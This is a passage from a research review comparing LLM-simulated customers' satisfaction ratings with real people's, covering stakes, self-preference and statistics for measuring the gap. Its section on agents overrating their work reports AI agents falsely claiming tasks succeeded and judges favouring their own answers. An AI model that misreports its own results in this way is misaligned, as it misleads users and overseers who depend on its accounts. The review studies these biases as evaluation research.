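The stakes explanation also has to account for why the model predicts ratings wrongly. A model doesn't have to lose money to predict how someone who has lost money would rate the assistant, just as a doctor can predict that an injection will hurt without having one. One possible reason for the error is that the transcript leaves out some of what the user had to put up with. It shows that the assistant asked for the order number three times, but not that each reply took 40 seconds or that Ruth had a bus to catch.

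If simulated users give higher ratings partly because they don't spend time and effort as people do, the gap between their ratings and people's should widen as conversations get longer. Researchers could check this in existing data by sorting conversations by number of turns. They would need to compare conversations with the same outcome, because more has often gone wrong in long ones.

### Callers who needed a bus

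Two older studies compare people who had a real need with people who were pretending to have one. In both, people called automated telephone services for bus times in Pittsburgh, so neither study used a language model as the caller.

For *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007), Ai, Raux and colleagues paid 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh to ask a spoken dialog system about three journeys. They compared 102 of these calls with 200 from the public. The participants stayed on the line longer and said more in each turn, while real callers interrupted the system and asked for help more often. The system completed 80.7% of the participants' calls and 67% of the real ones.

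That difference of almost 14 points is about as large as the gap between people and the most favourable simulated customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues. People who are only playing a part can evidently create an "easy mode" too. If both differences applied to the same assistant, they would add up, and simulated customers would differ from real customers more than the comparison with paid participants suggests.

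*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) compared three systems in the same way. The test callers were mostly speech researchers working through set scenarios.

| | Completed, test callers | Completed, real callers | Average call, test callers | Average call, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 155 seconds | 111 seconds |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 96 seconds | 80 seconds |
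| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 154 seconds | 126 seconds |

A developer relying on the test callers would have chosen System 3, but System 4 did best with the public.

In both studies, the conditions differed in more than the stakes. In the first, participants phoned from a quiet room on a landline, whereas some of the public may have been calling from the street. In the second, speech recognition made more errors with real callers, and Black and colleagues attribute much of the variation in completion to this. They also counted a call as a failure if the caller hung up without getting an answer, even though the caller's bus may have arrived. Neither study reports satisfaction ratings.

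### Parents who did not buy

Liang Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compares simulated users with customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. It uses 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking matches for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 led to a verified payment. Chen cut those transcripts off at the moment of payment so that later talk about the purchased service would not reveal the outcome.

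Chen took 374 of the conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers, and chose points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each parent's messages. At each point, a Claude model received the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. The prompt did not include whether the parent eventually paid.

A model from the same family then sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages. Chen numbered the stages by how close they are to a purchase: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The engagement-depth bias is the difference between the two messages' stages:

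$$D = \text{stage of simulated message} - \text{stage of real message}$$

For example, at one point a real parent replied "Busy", which counts as resisting (0). The simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering (3), so the bias was 3 − 0 = +3. Chen averaged the bias within each conversation and then across conversations.

| | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
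|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Average bias | | +0.40 | | +0.09 |

Among non-buyers, the share of messages at the deciding stage was 4.3% in both versions, so the simulated parents did not invent purchases. The main change was that fewer of them resisted and more deliberated. The effect was especially large after a sales pitch, when 45% of real replies and 75% of simulated ones were at the considering stage. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that trained its sales agent on these simulated parents would therefore teach the agent to overestimate how well pitching works.

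The results were similar when a DeepSeek model played the parents (+0.43 for non-buyers and +0.10 for buyers). The contrast was slightly larger when a DeepSeek model labelled the messages instead.

The simulator's average bias for buyers is low partly because positive and negative errors cancel out, though Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly. The bias was +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. The simulated buyers were too keen for most of the conversation, then not keen enough as the real buyers made up their minds.

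The contrast between buyers and non-buyers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even an ideal simulator would show one. Suppose 100 conversations are identical up to some point. Seventy of the parents have lost interest and reply "Busy" (0), and the other thirty ask about the price (3). A simulator that can't tell them apart, but gets the proportions right, will give an average of 0.9. It will look 0.9 too keen for the seventy and 2.1 too reluctant for the thirty, although it is correct overall:

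$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times (-2.1) = 0$$

The parents knew things about their budget and interest that did not come up in the conversation. Some of the difference between the parents and the simulator must come from this missing information. That may also be why telling the simulator it could lose interest barely reduced the difference.

Missing information does not explain why the average bias was positive in both groups. Non-buyers made up about 72% of the full data, so the average for a typical mix of customers would be

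$$0.72 \times 0.40 + 0.28 \times 0.09 \approx 0.31$$

An ideal simulator would score zero on this measure. The simulated parents were about a third of a stage too keen overall, and this is the more reliable result.

### What the sales study can say about stakes

Chen measured behaviour, not satisfaction. A parent can be happy with a polite sales agent and still not buy, or buy and think the agent was pushy. The study also covers a single market, in which parents often refuse indirectly, and no human checked the models' labels. It did not measure parents leaving the conversation, because it made every comparison at a point where the real parent had sent a message.

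The study had no people playing the parents, so it can't separate the effect of having nothing at stake from the effect of being a model. A person paid to continue the same conversations might also have asked about the price, since someone who is never going to buy has nothing to lose by asking. Chen's own explanation is that the data used to train models as assistants contain very few examples of people losing interest.

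Real users of ChatGPT also have something at stake, because they want answers to their own questions. Yet most of the models in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* disputed the assistant's replies more often than those users did. The models rarely chose to end the conversation and never changed the subject, which real users did in 6% to 10% of their replies. The models' instructions probably discouraged this.

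Simulated users don't feel effort or fatigue, which could explain both this result and the matchmaking one. A person who gets tired of arguing with an assistant or listening to a sales pitch can change the subject or leave. A simulated user can keep correcting the assistant or asking about prices without tiring. If so, having nothing at stake makes simulated users more persistent, but not necessarily more agreeable.

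### Saying yes when it costs nothing

People also behave differently when nothing is at stake. Economists have studied this most closely, by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. People usually overstate the amount, and the difference is called hypothetical bias.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about the size of the effect:

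| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Stated amount compared with real amount |
|---|---|---|
| Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* | 131 studies | About 2 times |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* | 77 studies of consumer goods and services | 1.21 times |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | 3.2 times |

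The figure for Penn and Hu's work comes from Misti Crane's article about it, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing* (2018).

The size of the bias depends partly on what people are asked to value. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at things people buy for themselves, and found a larger bias for more expensive products. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, notes that the problem is particularly severe for public goods such as environmental services, which people rarely pay for directly. However, several recent experiments report no significant difference between real and hypothetical choices.

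Hypothetical bias shows that people can be too favourable when their approval has no consequences for them, but it is only a partial parallel to satisfaction ratings, because real customers also risk nothing by answering a survey. Ruth could lose her refund, but not by giving the assistant a 5. The closest match in the survey used by Zhou and colleagues is the question about whether the rater would use the assistant again, since people can say yes without ever having to do it. GPT-5.1 answered that question more favourably than people did. If people's answers were already too favourable, the model's answers would be even further from what customers go on to do.

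Real stakes are also supposed to make people's answers less erratic, because people think harder when the result matters. Fitzgerald cites a review of 31 studies in which this happened almost every time. Simulated users have no stakes, yet their ratings often vary less than people's, as the twins' did in the shopping experiment, so they don't simply behave like participants who aren't trying.

### Telling a model that it has something to lose

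People can sometimes answer more realistically even when no real money is at stake. According to Crane, stressing to participants that their honest answers mattered reduced the difference between stated and real spending by 95%. Warning them about hypothetical bias, known as cheap talk, reduced it by 41%. The 41% figure may be optimistic. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies of cheap talk in detail, and only three found it clearly effective.

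Adding a line such as "you will lose 40 dollars if this refund fails" to the persona prompt may not have the same effect, judging by the evidence on promised rewards. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people will work, such as counting the zeros in a table. They varied whether the prompt promised money for each correct answer and whether it told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither made a detectable difference to accuracy.

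These tasks work with people because people find effort unpleasant and try harder when they are paid for it. A model's accuracy seems to depend on its ability. Every model got all the additions right, so a reward could not improve those scores, but the models solved only 25% of the sudoku puzzles and still did no better when promised money.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar result for four tasks, including sales and debate. Prompts that restated the model's goal as an incentive barely changed its behaviour. The paper concludes that such wording has no effect unless the actual reward or decision rule changes too.

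Neither study asked for satisfaction ratings, and a rating may be easier to shift than a sudoku score. Gupta and colleagues did find that models gave more lenient verdicts when told about consequences, but those consequences fell on someone else.

Even if adding a line about money to the prompt lowered the ratings, it would be hard to say why. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites research showing that a change to the prompt can alter the kind of person the model simulates. A model told that Ruth can't afford to lose 40 dollars might play a poorer or more anxious customer, who would have rated the assistant differently even with no money at stake.

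### Paying half the participants by result

The clearest test would change the stakes for human participants, since researchers can pay them. All participants would play the same customers with the same assistants. Half would receive a flat fee, and the other half a smaller fee plus a bonus if the assistant got them the right refund or booking. The bonus must depend on the result, not the rating, or participants would have a reason to adjust their ratings.

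The experiment also needs at least two assistants, one good and one poor. Fitzgerald points out that an experiment can find no average difference between real and hypothetical stakes even though stakes change the effect of the treatment being tested. In one example, an incentive made people say they were less willing to get vaccinated but made them more likely to do it. The invented ratings below show how this could happen with satisfaction.

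| | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People on a flat fee | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| People paid by result | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Simulated users | 4.3 | 3.8 |

With the good assistant, the satisfaction gap between simulated users and people is 0.1 points whether people receive a flat fee or are paid by result, so researchers who tested only that assistant would conclude that stakes don't matter. With the poor assistant, the gap is 0.8 for people on a flat fee and 1.6 for people paid by result, so half of the larger gap comes from the stakes. Stakes also widen the good assistant's lead over the poor one, from 1.2 points among people on a flat fee to 2.0 among people paid by result. Among simulated users, the lead is 0.5.

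People who can win a bonus might also argue harder, which would change the conversation as well as the rating. Having outside readers rate both groups' transcripts would help separate these two effects, just as it would help separate easier conversations from lenient ratings.

To keep the bonus affordable, Fitzgerald recommends paying a randomly chosen part of the group, as long as everyone knows the odds in advance. A bonus is still a weaker incentive than Ruth's, because she would lose money she already had. Researchers could match her situation more closely by giving participants the money at the start and taking it back if the refund failed.

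The same experiment could test the effect of felt burdens by delaying every reply by 30 seconds for half of each group. If the delay didn't change what people wrote, the transcripts would look the same with and without it, so any drop in people's ratings would come from a burden that a simulated user could not have detected. The researchers could then add the waiting times to the transcripts and ask the model to rate them again. If its ratings fell as far as people's had, the model would have needed only to be told about the wait, not to experience it.

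## Whether agents overrate their own work

A simulated user may also give a high rating because it is partly judging itself, and often an assistant from the same model family.

A model's self-assessment can be biased in several ways. It may be overconfident, judging that an attempt succeeded when it failed. It may show self-preference, favouring text that it or a related model wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a further effect, in which a model judges identical work more leniently when the conversation makes it look like the model's own.

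| Bias | What might happen with Ruth | Ratings it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The model thinks it has got her refund, but nobody issued one | Task completion |
| Self-preference | It likes the assistant's replies because they read like its own writing | Service quality, human-likeness |
| Self-attribution bias | It goes easy on Ruth's decisions because it made them | Satisfaction with the choice or result |

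### Thinking the job is done

Agents greatly overestimate their success on programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks that involved changing several files of an existing program. A second agent running the same model then read each change and estimated the chance that it was correct, without seeing the test results.

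| Model | Average estimate | Estimate when told to look for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 47% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished good work from bad. Given a successful change and a failed one, a model rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates, but GPT's fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, so it got no better at spotting failures.

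Agents also overrate their own work on websites. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on sites altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order. *StressWeb* (2026) reports that, on altered websites, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

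In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models carried out tasks as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. All eight judged their performance more accurately after the tasks than before them, but still generally overestimated how much they had done. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models for false completion claims, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's faults in coding.

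Agents' overrating of their own work may have little to do with whose work it is. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's changes on 25 of the tasks. Both models rated GPT's changes higher. GPT gave its own changes an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. This ranking was consistent with the full set of tasks, on which GPT had succeeded more often than Gemini. But all four averages were far above either model's success rate on the full set, so the models overestimated each other's work as well as their own.

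In a satisfaction survey, this makes overconfidence hard to distinguish from ordinary leniency. A model that believes Ruth's refund has gone through might be overrating its own effort to get one, or it might be trusting the assistant's report. In the browser study by Li and colleagues, simulated users believed the assistant's report in many runs where the assistant had failed.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

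Early work on self-preference had trouble separating bias from quality. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to favour them. But a model could favour its own summaries without being biased, either because they are better than its rivals' or because it is a poor judge and sometimes chooses its own bad answer by accident.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated that study and three others with a control for accidents. They took questions on which a model had given a worse answer than a rival, and measured how often it still voted for its own answer. They then replaced its answer with another model's worse answer to the same question and measured again:

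$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own worse answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's worse answer})$$

If the model is simply a poor judge, $\Delta$ should be about zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control.

For the news summaries, the effect reversed. On one set of articles, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 47.2% of the time, 22.8 percentage points less often than it voted for other models' worse summaries. Self-preference remained in some cases, such as a broad multiple-choice test on which Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

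Most of those models were old by 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found clearer self-preference in eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that ranking a good answer highly would not count as self-preference.

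Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the other models did. The average difference was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the author of each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of questions. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or reasoning.

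A model that writes and judges by the same standards would prefer its own answers even if it could not recognise them as its own, so this preference need not be favouritism. Similarly, a doctor who thinks good advice is brief will write brief answers and prefer them in other people's work. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so it is unclear whose standards were better.

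### From places to points

Self-preference looks much smaller in scores, which satisfaction surveys use, than in rankings. Ansari and colleagues also had the models score each answer from 0 to 5. At the extremes, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other models did, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower.

A single model's difference mixes self-preference with general strictness, since a strict model marks everyone down, including itself. Averaging over all eight models removes the strictness. Each model's strictness counts once when it scores its own answers, and once in the opposite direction through its share of the other models' comparisons:

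$$\frac{0.67 + 0.64 + 0.55 + 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.00 - 0.09 - 0.75}{8} = 0.17$$

That is about 3% of the scale, whereas 1.22 places is 17% of the possible range of ranks. The answers' scores were close together, so a small increase in score could move an answer up several places. Five of the eight models had average totals between 20.4 and 21.7 out of 25.

The same calculation gives 0.17 for the study's longest conversations, in which a model played a doctor talking to a simulated patient. This setting is closer to customer service, although the models that did the scoring had not played the patient.

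### Does it extend to related models?

The model that rates an assistant is often a different model from the same family, as with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Ansari and colleagues found that the two models in a family ranked their family's answers, on average, 1.27 places more favourably than models outside the family did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers.

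Their two averages are enough to separate the effects. Let $s$ be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than models from other families do, and let $b$ be the same figure for its relative's answer. The earlier figure of 1.22 compares a model with seven others, one of which is its relative, so

$$s - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s+b}{2} = 1.27$$

Solving these gives $s \approx 1.4$ and $b \approx 1.2$. On average, the models favoured related models' answers nearly as much as their own. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by choosing a different model from the same company to play the customer.

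Shared style may be an important part of this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores, but other models also scored strong sets highly.

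Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two models that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. Software could identify who had chosen a set about half the time, so the models had recognisable tastes, but they did not reward those tastes in their scores.

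### Marking work as one's own

A model can also be lenient because of how the work is presented. Khullar and colleagues tested this with programming tasks. In one condition, the code appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the other, the same code appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.

When the code appeared in a new conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working piece higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code appeared in the model's earlier message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Ratings rose mostly for faulty code. The effect was strongest when the model really had written the code, and often disappeared when another model had written it.

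Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference, usually no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues concluded that labels alone have a clear effect, but the effect they measured was also small. They matched sets of story elements that a model had scored about equally, then described each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range, regardless of who had chosen the set.

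Company names have less predictable effects than the word "own". In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a blog post as Claude's raised its scores and labelling it as Gemini's lowered them, whichever model was judging. This looks more like a reputation effect than self-preference.

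In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three newer models score four texts he had written himself, under various filenames. When the filename named the judge's own model family rather than a rival's, the average score changed by −0.04 points out of 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. The effects on some individual texts were larger. With its own name in the filename, Claude scored one text 0.75 points higher and another 0.56 points lower.

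### Which half of the conversation is the model's own?

In the usual setup for simulated users, only Ruth's messages occupy the model's own turns. If the model goes easy on its own turns, as Khullar and colleagues' result suggests, it should be lenient towards Ruth rather than the shop assistant.

An agent's bias toward its own work could even lower its rating of the service. Suppose a model is playing a customer, Ruth, and gives the wrong order number, which confuses the conversation. If the model overlooks that mistake, it may attribute the confusion to the assistant. The same bias could raise Ruth's satisfaction with a decision she made, such as accepting a replacement kettle.

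The persona might have a similar effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tests, models tended to link positive words with the name of whichever model they identified as. If this carries over to human characters, a model told it is Ruth would favour Ruth, even over an assistant that runs on the same model.

Some developers instead paste the finished transcript into a new conversation and ask for a rating there. This removes the cue that mattered most in the coding experiment, though the model could still rate the assistant's replies more favourably because they resemble its own writing.

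### What the satisfaction ratings show

Self-preference could explain GPT-5.1's favourable ratings of GPT-5.2, but Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns in other companies' models. Their agreement scores allow a rough check, because if OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI's assistant, their ratings would probably be further from people's than those of other companies' models. On average, ratings from the six OpenAI models in the commercial group differed from people's by 26% of the scale, compared with 25% for the six Claude models and 28% for the six Gemini models. These figures measure only the size of the gap, so they can't rule out a small preference, but they show no sign of a large one.

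The same study's test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant doesn't settle the question either. All five simulated users have exactly the same agreement scores as they did with GPT-5.2, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues reused the original ratings.

GPT-5.1 was slightly strict about task completion when it rated conversations that people had held. This suggests that a model won't always overestimate success when it reads somebody else's conversation. It isn't evidence against agents being overconfident about their own work, because GPT-5.1 hadn't attempted the tasks itself.

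The planning study by Wang and colleagues is a better test of self-assessment bias because the simulated users rated their own conversations. They gave higher scores than third parties did. But GPT models played both the users and the assistants, so self-preference, self-attribution bias and ordinary leniency could all have contributed.

The shopping experiment is the hardest result for this account to explain. In Sun and colleagues' data, the twins were about half a point less satisfied with the products they had chosen than people were with theirs.

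Self-assessment bias could still have raised the twins' ratings. The bias is the difference between someone's rating of their own choice and an independent judge's rating of it, and no independent judge rated these products. Suppose other shoppers would have given the twins' products an average of 3.5 and people's products 4.0. Both the twins' actual average of 3.97 and people's average of 4.5 would then be about half a point too high, and the gap between the groups would come from the products rather than from a difference in bias.

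### Swapping the rater and the assistant

A clean test of self-preference needs at least two model families, each serving as both the assistant and the rater. People would hold conversations with both assistants. Models from both families would then rate all the transcripts, with the assistants' names removed. These are invented averages on a five-point scale:

| Rater | Assistant from family A | Assistant from family B |
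|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Model from family B | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| People | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The preference for one's own family is the average of the matching pairs minus the average of the mismatched ones:

$$\frac{4.2 + 3.8}{2} - \frac{3.9 + 3.7}{2} = 0.2$$

Any difference in the assistants' quality or the raters' strictness does not affect this result. People's ratings average 3.4, so the satisfaction gap is 0.6 points when the rater and assistant come from the same family and 0.4 when they don't. Self-preference therefore accounts for a third of the 0.6-point gap.

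Family A's ratings alone would be misleading. Its model rates its own family's assistant 0.5 points higher than the other, but people also prefer that assistant, by 0.2 points.

Self-attribution bias needs a different comparison, in which the transcript stays the same and its presentation changes. In one version, the survey follows directly after Ruth's last message, so her messages are in the model's own turns. In the other, the model sees the same transcript in a new conversation, as an exchange between a stranger and an assistant. The persona and the survey questions should be identical in both. Researchers would also need transcripts in which a person wrote Ruth's messages, and would place these in the model's turns as if it had written them:

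| Who wrote Ruth's messages | Shown as the model's own | Shown as a stranger's |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| A person | 3.8 | 3.7 |

In this invented example, presenting a conversation as the model's own adds 0.3 points to the rating if the model wrote Ruth's side and 0.1 if a person did. The model would be responding partly to the layout and partly to its own writing. If the presentation made no difference to the ratings, self-attribution bias would not be contributing to the satisfaction gap.

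The transcripts should include plenty of failures, since the effect in the coding experiment was largest for faulty work. The survey should have separate questions about Ruth's decisions and the assistant's service, because leniency towards Ruth could raise one rating and lower the other. To measure overconfidence, researchers could ask the model how likely it is that the refund went through, and compare its answers with the shop's database.

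## How to measure the gap

Researchers compare simulated and human ratings with several statistics, and the choice of statistic can determine whether a simulated user looks accurate. A developer usually wants to know one of three things: whether simulated ratings are too high or too low overall (level), whether they fall when the service gets worse (sensitivity), or whether they put competing assistants in the right order (ranking). A simulated user can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

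### Four raters with the same average error

Suppose Ruth's shop chooses eight tasks and lists them from easiest to hardest. One person does each task and rates the assistant from 1 to 5. Four simulated users then rate the same eight conversations, with these invented results:

| Task | Person | Lenient | Harsh | Flat | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
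| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Let $h_i$ be the person's rating on task $i$, $s_i$ the simulated user's rating and $n$ the number of tasks. The satisfaction gap $G$ is the average signed difference. Dividing it by $R$, the distance from the lowest answer to the highest, makes questions with different scales comparable. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the plus and minus signs before averaging:

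$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - h_i) \qquad\quad \frac{G}{R} \qquad\quad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s_i - h_i|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares whole distributions. For each answer $k$, take the share of ratings at $k$ or below, $F(k)$, and find the largest difference between the simulated user and people:

$$D = \max_k |F_s(k) - F_h(k)|$$

| | Lenient | Harsh | Flat | Scrambled |
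|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction gap | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Gap as a share of the range | +25% | −25% | +25% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KS statistic | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 |

The mean absolute error is the same for all four simulated users, so it doesn't distinguish a generous rater from a harsh one. The satisfaction gap does, but it is +1.0 for both Lenient and Flat, even though Lenient's ratings change whenever the service does and Flat's stay the same. The KS statistic separates those two, since five of the eight people gave a 3 or lower and Flat never did. Scrambled has no satisfaction gap and its ratings have the same distribution as people's, but they are off by two points on half the tasks.

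Reporting the share of each answer alongside the KS statistic shows where the ratings cluster, which a single number can't do. *Plausible but Not Valid* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which ignores the order of the answers, so changing people's 4s to 5s could count as much as changing them to 1s.

Mean absolute error can also reward a simulated user for giving the same moderate rating every time. A fifth simulated user that always answered 3 would have an error of 0.75, lower than any of the four. The constant answer with the lowest error is always the human median, so researchers should report its error alongside the model's.

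### Pairing tasks and counting people

Some tasks are harder than others, and a comparison that ignores this treats the variation in difficulty as noise. If the shop compares Lenient's eight ratings with people's as two unrelated groups, the gap of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.46 and is only just distinguishable from zero. If it subtracts the ratings task by task, the difference is exactly 1 for every task. Real ratings never differ this consistently, but pairing them helps whenever both raters respond to the same variation between tasks. It doesn't help with Flat, where the gap has a standard error of 0.33 either way.

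Several sessions from one person also count for less than the same number from different people. If $N$ people each give $m$ ratings, and the ratings from one person have a correlation of $\rho$, the human average is about as precise as one from this many independent ratings:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 80 human ratings in the Rufus experiment would be worth about 53.

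Running the simulated users more often can't make up for a shortage of people. The standard error of an unpaired gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n_h} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s}}$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of human and simulated ratings, and $n_h$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of ratings. With 25 people and a human standard deviation of 1 point, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.2. Ten thousand simulated sessions would not bring it any lower.

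### How much people disagree

Two samples of people differ somewhat by chance, and even a perfect simulated population would show this much error. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls this difference the human floor. Researchers find it by calculating the same statistic between two samples of people.

A digital twin's accuracy is better judged against how well a person agrees with their own earlier answers. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a model predicted people's answers to 68 questions with an average accuracy of 0.76, close to the 0.82 that people reached when they answered the same questions twice. The model also tended to do worse on questions that people answered inconsistently (a rank correlation of 0.64). However, similar averages can hide large differences between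 individuals, according to the paper.

It is natural to judge a model that reads a conversation and rates it as an outsider against how well two human readers agree. The wrong comparison can make a model look much better or worse. Two large groups of people will have nearly the same average rating even if any two members often disagree, so a digital twin, which simulates one particular person, will look poor compared with the agreement between groups and perhaps quite good compared with the agreement between individuals.

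### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine behaviour, task success and ratings in one score out of 100, the User-Sim Index:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four $D$ scores cover how the simulated user writes, how it gives out information, how it asks for and expresses clarity, and how it reacts to errors. ECE, a calibration error, compares the assistant's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with people. Eval measures rating agreement as $100(1-\text{MAE})$, with every survey answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

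Each $D$ score averages several comparisons between a simulated figure $M$ and a human figure $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Like mean absolute error, the score doesn't show whether the simulated value is too high or too low. A simulated customer who is twice as polite as people and one who is half as polite both score 67.

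The best of the 31 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for groups of people measured against each other. But a high index doesn't mean that a model's ratings are close to people's. In the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku had the best rating agreement of all (78.3) and the lowest index of the eight commercial models:

$$\frac{22.1 + 55.7 + 72.1 + 56.9 + 85.7 + 78.3}{6} = 61.8$$

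The model's scores of 22.1 for writing style and 55.7 for handling information pulled its average down. It has the highest rating agreement in the full list of 31, and three other commercial models have a lower index. A developer who chose by the index, but needed a model only to rate finished conversations, would pass over the one whose ratings came closest to people's.

Ratings have little influence on the index because they make up only a sixth of it and vary little between models. Rating agreement ranges from 61.6 to 78.3, which can move the index by at most 2.8 points, while the index ranges over 29 points. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

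Even then, the four invented raters above would all score 75 for rating agreement, which is typical of the real models.

The human figure for rating agreement, 97.4, also looks too high. It implies an average difference of 2.6% of the scale, or about a tenth of a point on a five-point question. People who held separate conversations about the same task would have to give almost identical answers. That seems unlikely, because most of the pairs studied by Dou and colleagues rated the same assistant differently on the same topic. The human figure may come from comparing group averages, which vary much less than single ratings. If so, the 19-point gap between people and Claude 3 Haiku exaggerates how much worse the model is than another person at matching someone's ratings.

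### Calibration error by difficulty

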